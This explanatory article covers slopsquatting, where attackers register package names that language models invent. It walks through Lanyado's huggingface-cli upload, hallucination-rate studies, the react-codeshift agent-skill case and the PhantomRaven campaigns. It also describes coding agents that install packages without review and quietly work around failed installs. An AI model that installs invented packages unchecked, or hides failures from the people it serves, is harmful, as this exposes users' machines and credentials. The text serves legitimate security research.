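# The Hallucinated "huggingface-cli" Package and Slopsquatting

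## Bar Lanyado's huggingface-cli experiment

Slopsquatting is the practice of registering a software package under a name that language models invent, so that people or programs following a model's advice install the registrant's code. In the best-known test of the idea, security researcher Bar Lanyado uploaded an empty package called huggingface-cli to a public download site around the start of 2024 and counted the downloads.

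A package is reusable code that a developer installs by name, and a registry is the public store that holds packages. Python programmers mostly use a registry called PyPI, and JavaScript programmers mostly use npm. When a developer types a short command, such as "pip install" followed by a name, the installer fetches whatever the registry holds under that name. Almost anyone can open an account and claim an unclaimed name. An npm package can include a script that runs during installation, and pip may run a Python package's own build code, so installing the wrong name can be enough to run a stranger's program on a developer's machine.

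Attackers exploited wrong package names well before language models wrote code. In typosquatting, they register a misspelling of a real package's name and wait for people to mistype it. Dependency confusion doesn't require a typing error. Many companies keep internal packages in a private registry, but an installer that also checks the public registry may choose whichever copy has the higher version number. An attacker who learns an internal package's name can therefore publish a public package with the same name. Alex Birsan made this technique known in February 2021. According to Andrew Nesbitt, a developer who writes about package managers, Birsan got his code into more than 35 companies, including Apple and Microsoft, and earned over $130,000 in bug bounties. In slopsquatting, the wrong name comes from a model, so the victim can type it correctly and still install the attacker's package,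 even if no real package ever had that name.

The term "slopsquatting" was coined in April 2025, after Lanyado's experiment. Nesbitt was talking with Seth Larson, who works on security at the Python Software Foundation, about package registries' logs of failed requests. Each entry records the name of a nonexistent package that somebody tried to install, so anyone reading the logs could see which invented names were most worth registering. Nesbitt remarked that the attack needed a good name, Larson suggested "slopsquatting" ("slop" is slang for low-grade AI output), and Nesbitt posted it on the social network Mastodon, where it caught on. Lanyado had called the attack "AI package hallucination", but "package hallucination" now usually means only the model's error of referring to a package that does not exist in the registry.

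### The studies of 2023 and 2024

Lanyado did his first study while working at the security company Vulcan Cyber. In *Can you trust ChatGPT's package recommendations?*, Lanyado (2023) took popular questions on more than 40 subjects from the programming forum Stack Overflow, kept the how-to questions, and put them to GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. After each answer, he asked for more packages that would do the same job. He then extracted the install commands from the replies and checked whether each package existed.

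More than 40 of the 201 questions about Node.js, a system for running JavaScript outside the browser, produced at least one unpublished package name. More than 80 of the 227 questions about Python did too. Together, that is at least 120 of 428 questions, or about 28%. In a later summary of the same work, Lanyado gives the total as 457 questions and the share as almost 30%. He does not explain the 29 additional questions, but they hardly change the result.

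He also staged the full attack, playing both attacker and victim. He published an npm package under one of the invented names, asked ChatGPT a similar question as an ordinary user would, received the same name, and installed the package. On installation, it sent the machine's hostname and a directory path to a server. This showed that the attack could work. He made the later upload to find out whether strangers would install such a package.

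By then Lanyado had moved to Lasso Security, a company that sells protection for language-model systems. On 28 March 2024 he reported a much larger version of the study in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*. It covered more than 100 subjects in five programming languages (Python, Node.js, Go, .NET and Ruby) and four models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, Google's Gemini Pro, and Coral from the Canadian company Cohere. The study's exact size is unclear, because Lanyado writes that he collected 2,500 questions, and then that he collected 47,803 after discarding some. The larger number may count conversations, since putting 2,500 questions in each of five languages to each of four models would produce 50,000, but this is a guess.

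Lanyado ran the models in LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models. He kept its default prompt, which instructs the model to admit when it does not know an answer, and he expected this to make the models invent packages less often.

| Model | Invented at least one package | Repeated an invented package |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 24.2% | 19.6% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 22.2% | 13.6% |
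| Gemini Pro | 64.5% | 14.0% |
| Coral | 29.1% | 24.2% |

The middle column is close to a per-response rate, the share of a model's answers that contain at least one nonexistent package name, but the unit here seems to be a whole conversation. According to Dark Reading's *Pervasive LLM Hallucinations Expand Code Developer Attack Surface*, Lanyado asked each model a coding question, then asked for a package to solve it, and then for ten more that would do the same. Few narrow programming tasks have eleven good packages, so a developer who asks once and takes the first suggestion would presumably meet invented names less often than the table implies. The 2023 study included a follow-up question, so its rates may also be higher than such a developer would see.

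For the right-hand column, Lanyado randomly chose 20 questions that had produced an invented package at the first attempt and asked each one 100 times on every model. He was measuring persistence, the tendency of a model to give the same invented name when asked the same question again. Because he sampled only questions that had already gone wrong, the figures describe the questions an attacker would care about rather than the average question. Even an invented name that recurs only one time in seven will keep reaching some of the people who ask.

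Lanyado found 215 invented package names common to all four models, with the largest overlap between Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5-Turbo and the smallest between Coral and GPT-4. He told Dark Reading that the models also produced the same names in response to quite different questions on a similar subject. An attacker would therefore not need to know which assistant a victim used or how the victim would phrase the request.

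Attackers can't register every invented name. Go has no central registry and its packages live at web addresses, so many of the invented addresses fell under a domain or GitHub account that somebody already owned. The .NET registry reserves certain prefixes for companies such as Microsoft and Google. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes*, a DeepLearning.AI summary that draws on The Register, gives the most detailed figures. GPT-4 invented packages for 30.9% of Go questions and 28.7% of .NET questions, against 25% for Python, 23.5% for Ruby and 19.3% for Node.js. Because of the naming restrictions, an attacker could have exploited only 2.9% of the Go cases and 21.2% of the .NET cases. The Python and Node.js registries, PyPI and npm, had no comparable barrier.

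### A real command and an empty package

One of the Python package names that kept appearing was huggingface-cli, which was for years the name of a real command-line tool but not of the package that installs it. The tool comes with huggingface_hub, a Python package from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The installation command in Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)* guide is pip install -U "huggingface_hub[cli]", where the part in square brackets adds optional extras. The models used the tool's name as the package name and produced "pip install huggingface-cli".

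Lanyado registered the name huggingface-cli on PyPI. The PyPI listing, *HuggingFace integration*, shows version 0.1, with a 745-byte source file and no project description. Automated scanners also download packages from registries to check for malware, so a raw download count would have meant little. As a control, he uploaded a second dummy package under the nonsense name blabladsa123. Nobody would install it on purpose or on a model's advice, so its downloads would show how much automated traffic any new package attracts.

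Lanyado wrote that the empty package had more than 30,000 "authentic" downloads in three months and that the number was still rising. The Register reported more than 15,000 between December 2023 and March 2024, a figure that *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* repeats. Dark Reading reported more than 32,000, which could match Lanyado's count if its reporter asked him a little later. The gap between 15,000 and 30,000 is harder to explain because both figures cover about the same period. Lanyado's text gives neither a download total for the control nor a rule for deciding which downloads were authentic. One of the two figures may leave out traffic that the other includes, but no published source confirms this or rules it out.

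Sources differ on the date of the upload. The Register's account begins in December 2023, while *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* (Willison, 2024), a weblog note that borrows Lanyado's title, puts the upload in January. Willison may have just counted back three months from 28 March, which gives the end of December. The *Bar Lanyado* page of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, gives 1 December 2023, but the day looks like a default added to the month.

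Lanyado also searched GitHub and reported that several large companies used or recommended the package. The only example he named was the README, or introductory document, for GraphTranslator, a repository from research at Alibaba. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024) published the repository with a paper on connecting language models to models of graph data.

The other company named is Hugging Face itself. One of its projects required the wrong package, and according to *Hallucination Creates Security Holes*, the company removed the reference after Lanyado pointed it out. A change to Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for generating images, fits that description. A developer with the username sayakpaul removed the name from a list of required packages in *Update requirements.txt to remove huggingface-cli*, and the release notes, *huggingface/diffusers v0.27.0*, include the change. The developer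 gave no reason, so the connection to Lanyado's warning is likely but not certain.

### Who downloaded it, and why

Lanyado knew how many downloads there were and had some idea how many came from scanners, but he did not know what had led any particular person to type the command. His experiment therefore does not support the claim in SecurityWeek's *AI Hallucinated Packages Fool Unsuspecting Developers* that all of the 30,000 downloads were due to AI recommendations. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* is more careful, and lists generated code, bad advice on message boards and user error as possible causes.

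User error is a serious possibility because the name is so easy to guess. Someone who has read that huggingface-cli downloads models, and who does not have it, may well try to install it under that name. Homebrew, a package manager for Mac and Linux, has listed the tool under exactly that name in *brew install huggingface-cli*, although it is unclear whether it already did so in 2023. The tool also confused people before ChatGPT existed. Lightrun's *after install huggingface_hub with pip, the huggingface_cli command not found* reproduces a bug report, already under discussion in September 2022, from a user who had installed the correct package and still could not find the command. Such a user could have tried "pip install huggingface-cli" next without any prompting from a model.

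The control package, blabladsa123, cannot show how many people guessed the name huggingface-cli rather than getting it from a model, because nobody would guess a nonsense name. To separate the two groups, Lanyado would have needed a second name that was just as guessable but that models did not produce. The control may also underestimate how many huggingface-cli downloads came from scanners, since security tools have good reason to examine a new package more closely when its name includes that of a famous company.

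The 30,000 downloads do not mean that 30,000 people chose to install the package. The Diffusers reference was in a requirements.txt file, which lists packages for pip to install together. Every fresh setup from such a file, including those on automated test machines, downloads every package listed, and the person running it doesn't have to read the names. A single mistaken line in a busy project can therefore cause many downloads, whether a person or an AI model wrote it.

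The Alibaba README has the same weakness as evidence. It proves that a wrong install command got into a real project's documentation, which matters because readers tend to trust such documents, but it does not show where the command came from. The source may have been a model, another repository or the writer's memory, and Lanyado offers no evidence to decide between these. The command has since been removed from the README, which now has users install from a requirements file and fetch the models with the version-control program git.

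Lanyado's upload may itself have caused some of the adoption he found. A diagram in the GraphTranslator README has a file name that reads as a timestamp of 29 January 2024, which is later than most of the dates given for the upload. If the install line is no older than the diagram, GraphTranslator's developers wrote it when the command already worked. Before the upload, "pip install huggingface-cli" returned an error, so anyone who tried it would have learned that the name was wrong. Afterwards the install succeeded, and the user might then type huggingface-cli and find that it ran, because some other library had already installed huggingface_hub. (Some 200,000 libraries depended on that package by late 2025, according to Hugging Face's *huggingface_hub v1.0* (2025).) The count is therefore a poor guide to how many people were making the mistake before the upload, although a real attacker's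 package would benefit in the same way.

If PyPI had kept the failed-request logs that Larson and Nesbitt were discussing in 2025, they would show how often people requested huggingface-cli before it existed. Many requests before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would suggest that people were guessing the name, while a rise from near zero as coding assistants spread would suggest that it came from the models. Dated examples of the wrong command in old forum posts or repositories would also help, but neither Lanyado nor the press reports cite any.

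Such examples would also mean that the models may have learned the name from people who wrote the wrong command online, rather than invented it. Trend Micro's *The Mirage of AI Programming* notes that outsiders cannot easily tell whether a misleading answer is a hallucination or the result of poisoned training data, because they do not know what the data contains. The name's origin makes no difference to someone who runs the command, but it affects whether huggingface-cli can be used as a typical case, because a name that both people and models produce should attract far more traffic than one that only models produce.

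In the experiment, a package name that several models recommended and anyone could have registered was downloaded thousands of times within three months and appeared in the code or documentation of two large companies. How much of this the models caused is unknown and could be small, so the experiment supports a narrower claim than the headlines suggested.

### The ethics of the test

Spracklen and colleagues chose not to run this kind of test, for ethical reasons, in their much larger study of invented package names, which appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They published no packages under the names they had collected.

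The people who installed Lanyado's package had not agreed to take part in an experiment. The package was empty, but whoever controlled the PyPI account could have released a new version containing malicious code, so users' safety depended on Lanyado's good faith and on nobody stealing his password. His 2023 demonstration went further, because that package sent information back from the machine that installed it, and it was on the public npm registry, where a real user could have installed it on ChatGPT's advice. Birsan's code also sent information back, but his bounties came from companies that invite outsiders to test their systems.

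Lanyado's test could show whether people act on the package names that models invent, which prompting the models cannot. Uploading an empty package also kept the name from anyone who would have put malicious code in it. The test led to at least one repair, at Hugging Face, and GraphTranslator also dropped its line. The upload probably did more good than harm, but Lanyado could easily have been more open about it. A project description saying that the package was a placeholder and giving the correct install command would have helped anyone who read the page, and most of the downloads would presumably have happened anyway. Counting failed requests for the package would have involved no deception, but only the registry can do that, and Nesbitt has heard such logs described as "toxic waste" because attackers could use them to choose names to register.

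Hugging Face has since replaced the confusing huggingface-cli command with hf in version 1.0 of huggingface_hub, announced in October 2025. The tool is now also on PyPI as hf, so a user who guesses the package name from the command will be correct. An unrelated older package had used that name but moved elsewhere. Homebrew's *hf* listing gives huggingface-cli as a former name. It is unclear whether Lanyado's test influenced the decision.

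## How often models invent package names, and how often the names are registered

### The models of 2023 and 2024

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama et al., 2024) was the first large study of how often language models invent package names, and later studies still use it as their baseline. The researchers tested 16 models, including three commercial models from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo) and 13 open models such as CodeLlama, DeepSeek Coder and Mistral. About half of the prompts were popular Stack Overflow questions. For the rest, a language model turned the descriptions of the most downloaded packages on PyPI and npm into requests for code. Fourteen models wrote both Python and JavaScript and two wrote only Python, which gave 576,000 code samples.

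Package names are hard to extract from this code because an import statement names a module, and the module's name may differ from the package's. Python programmers install scikit-learn, for example, but import sklearn. Spracklen and colleagues therefore took names from install commands instead, but these appeared in only 7% of the output. To get the other names, they gave each code sample back to the model that had written it and asked which packages the code needed. They also repeated the original request and asked which packages would help with it. Then they looked up every name in lists of all the packages on PyPI and npm as of 10 January 2024. This method can undercount invented names, because any that somebody had already registered would be counted as real.

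The models gave 2.23 million package names, of which 440,445, or 19.7%, did not exist. These included 205,474 different names. The three commercial models averaged 5.2% and the open models 21.7%. In Python the rates ran from 3.59% for GPT-4 Turbo to 26.12% for the smallest CodeLlama, and every model that wrote both languages did worse in JavaScript. (The 3.59% often appears as GPT-4 Turbo's overall rate, but its JavaScript rate was 4.00%.)

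To measure how consistently invented names recur, Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced one and ran each prompt ten more times. Of the invented names, 43% came back in all ten repeats and 39% came back in none. An attacker can easily tell the two groups apart by repeating the prompt. Some of the repetition may come from the temperature setting. In the main experiment, the researchers requested package lists at a temperature of 0.01, which makes a model choose the most likely next token almost every time. The researchers don't say whether the repeats used the same setting.

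Of the invented names, 81% were each produced by only one of the 16 models. Most invented names were not close misspellings of real packages. The researchers measured this by edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one name into another. Of 76,489 invented Python names, 13.4% were one or two edits from the nearest real package, 37.9% were three to five edits away, and 48.6% were six or more away. Edit distance measures only spelling, so it cannot separate typing slips from pure inventions. For example, huggingface-cli is at most four edits from huggingface_hub but is not a misspelling of it.

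### Counting names and counting answers

Lanyado reported a package hallucination rate of 24.2% for GPT-4, while Spracklen and colleagues reported 4.05%. The two figures probably measure different things. Spracklen and colleagues give a per-mention rate, the share of all the package names a model gives that do not exist. Lanyado seems to count whole conversations that produced at least one invented name, which is closer to a per-response rate. Spracklen and colleagues present the difference as a large disagreement, and they swap Lanyado's figures for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 when making the comparison.

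If each name a model gives has a 5% chance of being invented, independently of the others, an answer with five names has about a 23% chance of containing at least one invented name (1 - 0.95^5). At a 4.05% chance per name, an answer needs between six and seven names to reach Lanyado's 24.2%. Lanyado asked for more packages after the first suggestion, so his conversations may have produced that many, and the two results may not conflict.

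This illustration does not reconstruct either study. Invented names are unlikely to be independent, since an obscure topic can produce several in one answer. If all five names in an answer were always right or wrong together, only 5% of answers would contain an invented name. The two studies also used different prompts, languages and methods.

*Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap between the two measures in real data. In one set of answers from three small open models, about 86% of the answers contained an invented name, while about 44% of the names were invented. Both figures are very high because the researchers kept only prompts that made the model invent a package more than half the time. When they reworded a sample of these prompts to ask for install commands, about 50% of answers contained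 an invented name, and when they asked for code, about 35% did. The wording of a request can therefore change the rate considerably even when the task and the model stay the same.

Another problem is that a simple registry check counts standard-library modules as invented packages when a model lists them as requirements. These modules are real, but they come with the programming language and so are in no registry. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, tested eight small open models and found that this mistake raised the average Python rate from 24.7% to 32.3% at ordinary settings. With one of the remedies they tried, the overestimate reached 9.4 percentage points. They argue that earlier studies made the same mistake, which would mean that some of the 2024 rates are too high.

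### The models of early 2026

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), Churilov put Spracklen's prompts to five models released up to March 2026 and collected 199,840 answers that April. The study's first three versions reported hallucination rates of 4.62% to 6.10% and listed 127 names that all five models invented. People still quote these figures widely, but version 4, from November 2026, replaces them with the lower ones below.

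| Model | Share of names invented | Share of answers with an invented name | Python names | JavaScript names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 4.38% | 2.04% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 5.13% | 1.67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 5.64% | 2.74% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 5.51% | 2.93% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 5.95% | 2.67% |

Here the per-response rates are lower than the per-mention rates, the reverse of the worked example, because many answers contained no package name and each model gave fewer than one name per answer on average. GPT-5.4-mini has the highest per-mention rate but the lowest per-response rate, mainly because it returned no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts. At the per-response rates, a user would see an invented name in roughly one in every 30 to 47 answers.

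The earlier versions had two main faults. They checked names against the fixed lists published with Spracklen's study, so a package registered after those lists were made counted as an invention. They also treated module names in import statements as package names, so correct code could count as a hallucination. For version 4, Churilov checked each name against the live registries by two methods, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, and compared each package's creation date with the time of the model's answer. A name counted as an invention only if no such package existed when the model gave it.

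For Claude Haiku 4.5, these checks cut the number of invented mentions from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 removed, 189 were module names of real packages, 51 were names of packages that already existed, and 44 were strings that no registry would accept as a name. The list of shared names fell to 104, 88 on PyPI and 16 on npm. Churilov also looked for standard-library modules among the names flagged earlier and found none, which suggests that Spracklen's published lists already accounted for them. The overestimate that Djire and colleagues describe may therefore have had little effect on the 2024 baseline.

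Churilov concludes that the newer models are about level with the best commercial models of 2024. In JavaScript, however, the 2026 models did better, inventing 1.67% to 2.93% of names, compared with 4.00% to 8.65% for the three GPT models in 2024. There was no improvement in Python, where they invented 4.38% to 5.95%, compared with 3.59% to 5.76%. The comparison is rough because Churilov took names from the models' answers and did not ask the models for lists of packages.

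Open models, or at least the best ones, have improved more clearly, with DeepSeek V3.2 falling within the commercial range. Small open models have not caught up. In the tests by Djire and colleagues, which already allow for standard-library modules, the share of invented names across four languages ranged from 16.1% to 47.9%.

The true rates for the 2026 models could be higher than the table shows. Spracklen's prompts have been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training. The prompts also concern packages that were popular in 2023 or earlier, and all 16 models Spracklen tested did worse on recent topics than on older ones. New prompts about 2026 packages would be a harder test, but nobody seems to have run one on these models.

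Models may also invent package names more often in less common languages. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (Zheng, Guan and Liu, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on writing code in Rust, whose packages are called crates. Of 48,494 crate references, 22.23% were invalid, but 45.47% of the invalid ones were real modules that the models had wrongly treated as separate crates. Excluding those leaves about 12% of all references. An invalid reference in Rust source code also doesn't download anything until somebody adds the name to the project's list of dependencies.

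These rates all come from ordinary requests, and models do far worse when the user's prompt contains a false package name. In one such test in *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), 16 of 17 models treated a nonexistent npm package as real when the user asked for help with it. DeepSeek V3.2 gave an install command, a usage example and a security tip for the package.

The models Churilov tested had no tools for looking up packages. There seems to be no comparable measurement for frontier models released after March 2026, or for coding agents, which write code and run commands, including install commands, on a user's machine. Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues write in *LLM Ghostbusters* (2026) that the latest frontier models have not improved on the original rates, but the research they cite appears to be an earlier version of Churilov's study. An agent that searches the registry before installing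 should invent fewer names, although a search cannot help much if an attacker has already registered the name.

### Why the same names come back

The 104 shared names are under 5% of the 2,282 different names in Churilov's study but about 42% of the invented mentions (2,699 of 6,363). This fits Spracklen's finding that most invented names come from a single model. Models produce many one-off names and a few very common ones, and an attacker would want the common ones.

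Persistence has a fairly simple explanation. A language model builds a name piece by piece, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next piece. If inventions came only from unlucky draws of improbable pieces, restricting the model to the likeliest ones would remove them. Spracklen and colleagues tried several restrictions of this kind, and the rate rose slightly. So the invented name is often the model's best guess, and the model will make the same guess again when it gets the same question. (Adding randomness makes matters worse. At the highest temperature OpenAI allowed, GPT-3.5's rate reached 31.8%.)

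This does not explain why models from different companies invent the same name. Churilov suggests two reasons. One is that documentation, tutorials and forum posts often refer to a package by the name of its command or module. Companies train their models on much of the same public text, so the models learn the same wrong association. The name huggingface-cli fits this explanation well, since it belonged to a command, not a package. The npm package in Lanyado's 2023 demonstration is a similar case. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* points out that the name the models gave was that of a real database, whose official package has a slightly different name.

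The other suggested reason is that models extend naming conventions too far. Ember, a JavaScript framework, has modules with names such as @ember/service, which look exactly like npm package names but exist only inside Ember's main package. A model that has seen many real packages named in this style may tell a user to install the module by itself. (In this case no outsider can exploit the error, because Ember's developers own every npm name that begins with @ember.)

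Churilov did not test either explanation, but the Rust study offers some support for the first. Zheng and colleagues separated real module names used as crate names from the other invalid names, and found that 55% of the module names came from more than one model, compared with 25% of the rest. This is what one would expect if confusion between modules and packages were a major source of shared errors. A stronger test would be to search a model's public training data for each invented name and check whether the shared names appear more often than names that only one model invented.

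Two other plausible causes have weaker support. Spracklen and colleagues found that only 133 of the 76,489 invented Python names had belonged to packages that later disappeared. Confusion between languages explains somewhat more, since 8.7% of the invented names belonged to real JavaScript packages.

### How often somebody registers the names

An invented name is dangerous only once somebody registers it. By 7 November 2026, about six months after the models produced them, 25 of the 2,282 names in Churilov's study (about 1.1%) had become real packages. One carried malware, and npm removed it. Another was a placeholder that its publisher described as a reservation, and a third was empty. Churilov did not inspect the other 22, so some may be malicious, and others may come from defenders or from developers who simply wanted the name.

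The study also accidentally tested whether publishing such names is dangerous. On 29 April 2026, Churilov privately sent the list of shared names to PyPI's security team and the security company Socket, then uploaded it to a public repository by mistake the next day. The list stayed there until November, and somebody else's public copy still exists. If attackers watch for such lists, they are likely to have registered the published names more often than similar unpublished ones.

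As far as the data can show, published names were not registered more often than unpublished ones. Of the 104 published names, one became a package (1.0%), compared with 24 of the 2,178 unpublished names (1.1%). The main test was a closer comparison between the shared names, which were published, and unpublished names that exactly four of the five models had invented, matched for length and frequency. None of the 87 published names in this test were registered, compared with 2 of the 101 unpublished names.

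This is weak evidence that publication is safe. The study had too few names to reliably detect a rise smaller than one from about 1% to about 10.5%, so it would probably have missed a doubling or tripling of the risk. The list also got little exposure, since an archived copy had only 20 downloads. A list on the front page of a popular security site might well have a different effect.

The 1.1% is also a poor estimate of how many invented names attackers hold, because it counts only new registrations. The study excluded names registered before April 2026, since they belonged to existing packages. There could be many such names. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports that half of the hallucinated names from small local models were already on PyPI as low-quality packages or lookalikes, although its prompts included deliberate bait.

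Churilov's models suggested at least 23 names used by malware that the registries had already removed. Thirteen were on npm, which had replaced the malicious packages with harmless placeholders, and ten were on PyPI. The models may have picked up the names from the malware or from reports about it, or the attackers may have chosen names that both people and models are likely to guess.

It is also unclear whether the people who registered the 25 new packages got the names from a model. A short, sensible name that is free in April may be taken by November because a developer thought of it independently. Churilov compared published invented names with unpublished ones, but not with equally plausible names that no model had produced. Lanyado's experiment also lacked that comparison. Without it, a registration rate of about 1% could be no higher than the normal rate for plausible names.

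## Cases since 2024 and installation by coding agents

A complete slopsquatting attack has four parts: a model invents a package name, somebody registers it, the package is malicious, and people or agents install it because a model recommended it. Security companies have reported several cases since Lanyado's test, but none clearly has all four.

| Case | Did a model invent the name? | Who registered it? | Was the package malicious? | Did a model's advice lead to installs? |
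|---|---|---|---|---|
| huggingface-cli (PyPI, 2023–24) | Yes | A researcher | No | Unknown |
| react-codeshift (npm, 2026) | Almost certainly | A researcher | No | Probably a few |
| One name from Churilov's study (2026) | Yes | Unknown | Yes | Unknown |
| PhantomRaven, a set of npm packages that includes unused-imports (2025–26) | Not shown | One operator | Yes, though the author denies it | Not shown |
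| Nearly 800 npm packages (August 2026) | Not shown | An attacker | Yes | Not shown |
| PromptMink, a set of packages aimed at cryptocurrency projects (2025–26) | No | Attackers | Yes | Probably, in at least one project |

The closest case is the malicious package in Churilov's study, but nobody has shown that its publisher got the name from a model or that anyone installed it because of a model's output.

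### react-codeshift

Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, found the name react-codeshift while looking for npx commands that refer to packages nobody had published. npx runs a JavaScript tool by name and downloads it from npm if the machine doesn't already have it. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, he reports that no package called react-codeshift had ever existed when he registered an empty one on 14 January 2026. By then, 237 GitHub repositories contained instructions to run it with npx.

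The invented name takes its first half from react-codemod and its second half from jscodeshift, two real tools that rewrite source code automatically. React-codemod comes from the developers of the React framework, and jscodeshift comes from Facebook. The invented commands also included file paths laid out like those of the real tools, so the commands would look right to most readers.

Eriksen traced every copy to a single commit of 17 October 2025, which added 47 machine-written agent skills to a public collection. An agent skill is a file of instructions that a coding agent loads to learn how to do a task. At least two of the 47 contained the wrong command, and apparently nobody checked them. About 100 of the 237 repositories are forks (copies of a whole repository), and one user put the file into more than 30 repositories of their own. One person translated the skill into Japanese and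 another replaced npx with a rival program, but neither noticed that the package did not exist. Many of the repositories' owners may never have used the skill.

Eriksen doesn't report asking any model for the name, so it is unclear whether models would invent it again. Whether models repeated the name mattered a great deal with huggingface-cli, because people mostly encountered it in a model's answer or in a document somebody had copied it into, such as the GraphTranslator README. But once a wrong name is in a skill, every agent that loads the skill receives it and may run the command itself, even if the agent uses a newer model that would never have invented the name. Names that older models have written down would therefore remain even if new models stopped inventing them.

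Agents probably did try to install react-codeshift, but it is less certain how many did or how often. Eriksen's chart shows about 74 downloads on the first day, then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 on the next five. He attributes the first day to security scanners and to servers that copy the registry, and the other 12 downloads to agents, because unused packages normally fall to zero after the first day. But the counts don't show who was downloading, and one person or one automated test could account for several. In his companion article, *npx Confusion*, Eriksen also dismisses another package's 83 downloads as noise, and react-codeshift's total was only 86.

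*npx Confusion* also gives an idea of how many downloads a wrong package name can attract when no model invented it. Aikido registered 128 unpublished names that it had found in documentation and scripts, and these drew 121,539 downloads in seven months. The most popular, openapi-generator-cli, had 3,994 in a single week. The real package has the same name with an organisation's prefix, so this is much the same kind of mistake as huggingface-cli. Agents may have made some of these downloads, but Eriksen found the names in ordinary project files and doesn't suggest that models invented them.

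### Malicious packages and supposed hallucinations

The usual example of a malicious slopsquatting package is unused-imports. Its name resembles that of eslint-plugin-unused-imports, a real add-on for ESLint, which checks JavaScript code for mistakes. In *What is Slopsquatting?*, another Aikido article, Durnas illustrates the attack with a hypothetical scene in which Claude offers to install the wrong package, but admits that Aikido can't prove what attackers intend with such names. In early February 2026 the package still had 233 downloads a week, which Durnas suggests could come from AI advice, outdated documentation or projects that already depended on it. npm has since blocked it.

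The package belonged to PhantomRaven, a campaign that Koi Security reported in October 2025. Koi found 126 npm packages with more than 86,000 downloads in total. Each contained only a harmless script but listed a dependency at a web address the publisher controlled. During installation, npm fetched the dependency and ran its code, which collected information about the developer and the machine.

Koi Security says the names were hallucinations that the attacker had registered, but its only evidence is that they look like names an AI "might suggest". Its report includes no model output containing any of the names. Koi also writes that victims installed the packages because of AI recommendations, citing other packages that list them as dependencies, but people could just as well have added those dependencies.

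Many of the names have a simpler explanation. All three of Koi's examples are names of real plugins without their standard prefix. ESLint and Babel, a tool that converts new JavaScript into older forms, let developers omit the prefix in configuration files. Somebody who sees "unused-imports" in such a file may well try to install a package by that name. Models were presumably trained on the same files and could make the same mistake, but nobody seems to have tested them on these names.

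Other names point to dependency confusion. *The Return of PhantomRaven* (Misal and Raj, 2026) describes 88 later packages, some named after a company's private packages. It calls the strategy slopsquatting, but uses the term to mean taking plausible unclaimed names, which doesn't require a model. Sonatype's *PhantomRaven* (2025), which adds 83 packages to Koi's list, describes the names as imitations of well-known brands and does not mention hallucination. One of the packages had a version numbered 99.0.0, which is useful for dependency confusion but doesn't attract people who follow a model's advice.

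The packages' author denies that they were malicious, and in March 2026 told Endor Labs, the security company that published Misal and Raj's report, that the data they collected was meant to show organisations their weaknesses and to support bug-bounty claims. This is plausible, since bug-bounty hunters publish many such packages. According to OpenSourceMalware, a site that tracks malicious code, bug-bounty packages made up between 25% and 41% of the malicious packages added to a public database between October 2024 and January 2025. Misal and Raj note that the code does not seem to have taken any passwords or access tokens, although Koi had reported that it stole them. But it seems fair to call the packages malicious whatever the author intended, because they secretly collected email addresses and details of people's machines, and the same operator was still publishing new ones in late April,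 according to *PhantomRaven Wave 5*, a report by the security company Mend.io.

The largest set of packages appeared in early August 2026, when an attacker published nearly 800 on npm in about 48 hours. They downloaded malware for Windows, Mac and Linux as soon as a program loaded them. The connection with AI comes from OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages*. Despite its title, the report only suggests that the names "appear to use" AI slopsquatting or random generation, and describes no test of any model. The Hacker News (2026) quoted this cautious wording, but the headline of Loupia (2026), *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA*, presents the suggestion as fact.

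A second analysis, Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages*, makes the AI explanation look unlikely. Sonatype found that the attacker seemed to generate names automatically from recurring terms such as "bigops" and "bnpl" (short for "buy now, pay later"). Combining words in bulk would rarely produce the few names that models often repeat. Many of the packages had version numbers beginning with 35, and OpenSourceMalware noticed a focus on Russian financial companies. This too may therefore have been dependency confusion, although neither report makes that argument.

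Even a single source can use the labels loosely. In a June 2026 podcast episode, OpenSourceMalware presented the npm package events-channel, which had 168,000 downloads, both as a confirmed typosquat and as an example of a hallucinated name. A name can be both, but only tests on models would show whether they hallucinate it. None of these reports includes such tests, which is a serious weakness because they take little work compared with analyzing malware.

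### When an agent runs the install command

When a chatbot suggests a command, a person has to copy and run it, and may notice that the package is unfamiliar. If an agent is allowed to install packages without asking, nobody gets that chance. Durnas cites automated build systems with broad permissions and Claude Code in the mode that skips permission requests. A malicious package can then steal passwords and keys from the machine before anyone has seen its name.

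The human check was often weak, though. Before downloading a package, npx asks for confirmation, but Eriksen points out that the prompt doesn't show who published the package or when, and he thinks nearly everyone just agrees. Agents may make more difference by hiding errors than by removing this check. A person who sees an installation fail because the package doesn't exist may correct the document that caused it, but an agent can try another tool and finish the task, leaving the wrong name in place for the next agent. This may partly explain why react-codeshift stayed in so many repositories for three months.

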